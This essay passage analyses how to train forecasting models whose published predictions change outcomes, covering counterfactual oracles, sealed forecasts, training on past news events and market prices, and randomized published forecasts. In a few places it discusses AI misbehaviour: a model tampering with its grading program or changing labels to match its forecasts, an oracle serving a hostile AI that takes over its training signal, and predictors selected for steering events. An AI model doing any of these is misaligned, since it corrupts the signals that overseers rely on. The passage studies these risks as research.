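Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a similar proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano for systems that learn from human evaluations. While the system is in use, evaluators choose a random sample of its cases after it has answered them, and label that sample for training. The system can't predict which cases they will choose, so it can't behave well in only those cases. The sample also reflects changes in the kinds of cases the system encounters, unlike a fixed training set.

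For a forecaster, the operator would have to choose at random whether to seal or publish each forecast after the predictor gives it but before anyone reads it. This ensures that the sealed cases resemble the published ones when the forecast is made. But the outcomes can still differ because people react only to the published forecasts, so a predictor that does well on the sealed cases may still be inaccurate on the published ones.

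Wei Dai describes the counterfactual oracle as ordinary supervised learning with independent labels, random selection and training that never stops. Continued training lets the oracle correct for changes in the outcome mapping. Wei Dai warns that it might perform very badly, and possibly harmfully, while it is still adjusting.

The adjustment can be very slow for long-range questions. A sealed forecast about an event five years away provides no label for five years, and the label then shows how inputs from five years ago related to the outcome. The forecast also has to stay hidden for as long as it might have been useful. Short-range questions provide labels sooner, but what a predictor learns about the next month may not apply to the next five years.

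Other objections concern what the trained system would pursue. In the discussion below the post, Wei Dai distinguished a model that tries to bring its forecast close to the label from one that tries to lower the error that the grading program reports. The two behave identically in training as long as neither can tamper with the program, so developers can't use test scores to distinguish them. Even the first model might try to change the label to match its forecast if it found a way. Wei Dai concluded that developers would need a model that acts as if it had no influence on the label, even when it does, and called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

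Wei Dai also worries that an oracle might predict that a hostile AI or government will take control of its training signal, and then give answers that serve that AI or government. No experiments support these scenarios, and they are hard to imagine for a simple risk score. They also apply at least as strongly to a predictor trained on influenced outcomes, so they aren't a reason to prefer that kind of training.

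### Past events on which nobody consulted the predictor

A developer can avoid the delay and the drawbacks of hiding forecasts by using events that have already happened. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* because they considered waiting for new events too slow. They also found prediction-market questions too few and too concentrated on certain topics. Most of these questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model can often be right by luck.

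The questions came from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions from each article, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. A second model removed questions that were unclear or that the article didn't answer. More than 40% of the questions it selected still contained the answer, so it rewrote or rejected them. After filtering, 52,183 of about 745,000 questions remained. Training without removing the leaked answers made the forecasts worse.

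Chandak and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning. The model received up to five passages from news articles published at least a month before the event resolved, and gave an answer and a probability. When the reward depended only on accuracy, its probabilities became unreliable. When the reward was a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding the two rewards gave the best results and reduced these answers to about 4%.

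The final test used 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, drawn from different newspapers. The trained model had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B but slightly less accurate than some other large models. It was also the most accurate of the models compared on 86 questions from another benchmark, FutureX.

These results show that training on past events can make a small model a much better forecaster, but they don't show that the training corrected mapping drift. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training on the questions in date order and in random order. If the mapping had changed greatly during the period, training on the newest questions last would probably have helped. Much of the improvement may have come from general skill at using evidence and judging confidence.

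Some of the labels also have the wrong dates, because newspapers can report an event long after it happened. An article from before the supposed resolution date may then reveal the answer. Chandak and colleagues checked their test questions for this, but checking the training questions would have cost too much. They also note that events in the news aren't typical of all events.

The trained model came too late to influence these outcomes, as with the questions that Turtel and colleagues used. That won't be true once a predictor is in wide use and its developer wants to update it. The developer could check the predictor's records and leave out every event that users had asked about, but the remaining events might be unrepresentative. People are more likely to ask about a close election than a safe one, so a predictor trained only on events nobody asked about might learn little about close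 elections. Published forecasts could also affect the remaining events indirectly. For example, a forecast that influences one central bank's decision may change what a neighbouring country's central bank does.

### Market prices instead of outcomes

On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a probability of about 0.4. A developer can train a predictor to match this price instead of waiting for the outcome. The price is also less noisy than a single outcome. If the true chance is 0.4, an outcome of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.49. A price with a typical error of 0.05 is as precise as the average of about 96 independent outcomes.

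Levy's (2025) Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, argues that prices are a better training target than outcomes. Levy first trained copies of a small model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy was rewarded based on the correct answer. Another was rewarded based on a random draw of either 0 or 100, in which an answer of 40 became 100 with 40% probability. This imitates the difference between learning from a probability and learning from a single outcome.

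After 512 problems, the model that learned from the correct answers had an accuracy of 0.75, while the one that learned from random draws averaged about 0.65. A third model, rewarded only for using the right format, reached about 0.675, so at this scale the noisy labels were no better than no labels.

Levy then trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on the prices of the 512 busiest markets on Polymarket. The smallest model's average cross-entropy, a measure of error, fell from 1.66 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But these figures measure how closely the models matched market prices, not how well they predicted the events.

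The models Levy trained on actual outcomes ended up answering 50% to every question. The comparison wasn't fair, because these models had questions from other sites and had to find information in old versions of Wikipedia articles. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says the outcome-based results are weaker evidence than they seemed, because the training formula included a step that later work found harms calibration.

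Other researchers, including Turtel and colleagues and later Chandak and colleagues, have trained models successfully on outcomes. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) concludes that outcome-based training on prediction-market questions has "evidently improved" models' forecasts. It describes a 35-billion-parameter model that learned to do its own searches, which reduced its calibration error by 31%. Levy's experiments give a good reason to expect a model to learn faster from prices when there are few questions, but they don't show that prices are better in general.

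Prices have a clearer advantage for long-range questions, because they are available immediately. Training on open questions also prevents a model from looking up the answers. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a forecaster trained by reinforcement learning on questions that resolved only after training ended, so the final outcomes couldn't serve as rewards.

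A predictor trained on prices also learns the traders' mistakes. If traders haven't yet noticed that the new governor is reluctant to raise rates, the price will reflect the old mapping. Training on professional forecasts in 2021 would have caused the same problem, because the forecasters misjudged the Federal Reserve.

Published forecasts can also move prices. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, an oracle predicts that a share price will rise, which leads investors to bid it up. In a prediction market, traders who trust the predictor may move the price towards its forecast within minutes. A developer who then trains the predictor on that price is partly training it on its own forecast, long before the event resolves.

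Recording the price before publishing the forecast prevents this direct effect, but traders' expectations about the forecast may still influence the price. In the interest-rate example, publishing 0.8 leads to a rise at 70% of meetings. Traders who expect the operator to publish 0.8, and who know how the bank reacts, will already pay about 70 cents, because they are estimating what will happen, including the forecast's effect. The price matches the uninfluenced chance of 0.4 only if traders expect no forecast or think it won't matter.

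### When influenced outcomes are unavoidable

Suppose the developer has collected enough sealed meetings for the predictor to learn that the uninfluenced chance of a rate rise is 0.4. If the operator publishes that figure, the bank will still raise rates at 50% of meetings. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* points out that the meaning of "accurate prediction" becomes ambiguous when predictions affect outcomes.

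A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs the uninfluenced figure, which sealed cases can supply. But the investor needs 0.6, which depends on the influenced mapping g_t. More sealed meetings won't reveal that mapping, because nobody reacts to a forecast they can't see.

A predictor that learns only from sealed meetings can't detect a change in people's reactions to its forecasts either. Suppose investors come to trust the predictor less, so that the chance of a rise after a published forecast q is now 0.3 + 0.25q. If the predictor publishes 0.6, the bank now raises rates at only 45% of meetings, and the forecast that would be accurate once published has fallen to 0.4. But the bank still raises rates at 40% of sealed meetings.

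There is an exception when people respond to forecasts by a known rule, though investors and central banks have no such rule. In Hudson's intensive care example, anyone who knows the 70% threshold, and the risks with and without extra care, can work out the effect of any forecast without publishing it. An operator could also impose such a rule. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues object that this takes decisions away from doctors, and note that a score that prescribes treatment would count as a medical device under UK regulations.

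### Varying the published forecast

In most other cases, the operator has to publish forecasts and see what happens. The most reliable way to learn from the results is to vary the forecasts at random. Suppose the operator publishes 0.4 before some high-inflation meetings and 0.8 before others, choosing between them by a coin toss. The bank raises rates at 50% of the first group and 70% of the second. The strength of the influence is then

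(0.7 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.5

The constant of 0.3 and the stable forecast of 0.6 follow from this as before.

Hardt's method gets the same figures from successive updates, but the figures will be wrong if the bank changes its behaviour between them. Random variation avoids this problem because the operator publishes both forecasts during the same period. A change in the governor's attitude would affect both groups of meetings equally on average, so it would not look like an effect of the forecast.

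The main difficulty is that this method needs many cases. To estimate the strength of the influence with a standard error of 0.1, the operator would need about 290 meetings for each of the two forecasts. A single central bank would take more than 70 years to hold them all, so the method only works with many banks that react in similar ways, or with events as common as hospital admissions. Two forecasts also cannot show whether the effect is linear. If people act only when a forecast passes some threshold, the operator would have to test more values to find that threshold.

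Publishing 0.8 as a sincere forecast is also dishonest when the best estimate is 0.6. The operator could tell users that the published figures include random variation, though this might change how they react. Publishing 0.55 and 0.65 would mislead people less, but the operator would need about 4,800 meetings for each forecast because the two are so close. Some of the variation could come from forecasts the operator would publish anyway, such as those of two versions of the predictor, as long as the operator chooses at random which version users see.

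The developer can train the predictor only on sealed cases, so that it estimates f_t, and train a separate reaction model on the published cases. The reaction model takes the inputs and the published forecast and estimates the chance of the outcome. A simple program can then search for a forecast that equals the reaction model's estimate when that forecast is published. In this example, it would find 0.6.

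The reaction model takes the published forecast as an input, so it doesn't attribute the forecast's effect to the bank itself. It also gets no reward for steering events, because the operator chooses at random which forecast to publish. That protection would disappear if the developer kept whichever reaction model led to the most accurate published forecasts, because this would favour models that make events easier to predict, just as selection among live predictors does.

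An update to one of the two models can sometimes be used to update the other. Suppose the developer learns from sealed meetings that the uninfluenced chance has fallen from 0.4 to 0.3. If publication still changes the bank's behaviour in the same way, the developer can lower the constant in the reaction formula from 0.3 to 0.2. The new forecast is 0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which the developer can calculate without new outcomes from published forecasts. The developer would still need to publish varied forecasts from time to time to check that people's reactions hadn't changed.

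The search can also find more than one forecast, as it would in the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues. Heitzig warns that any rule for choosing among such forecasts can become a way to steer events, and proposes an oracle that reports a set of values so that it doesn't have to choose. A perfect reaction model would not remove this problem, because all of these forecasts are equally consistent with how people react.
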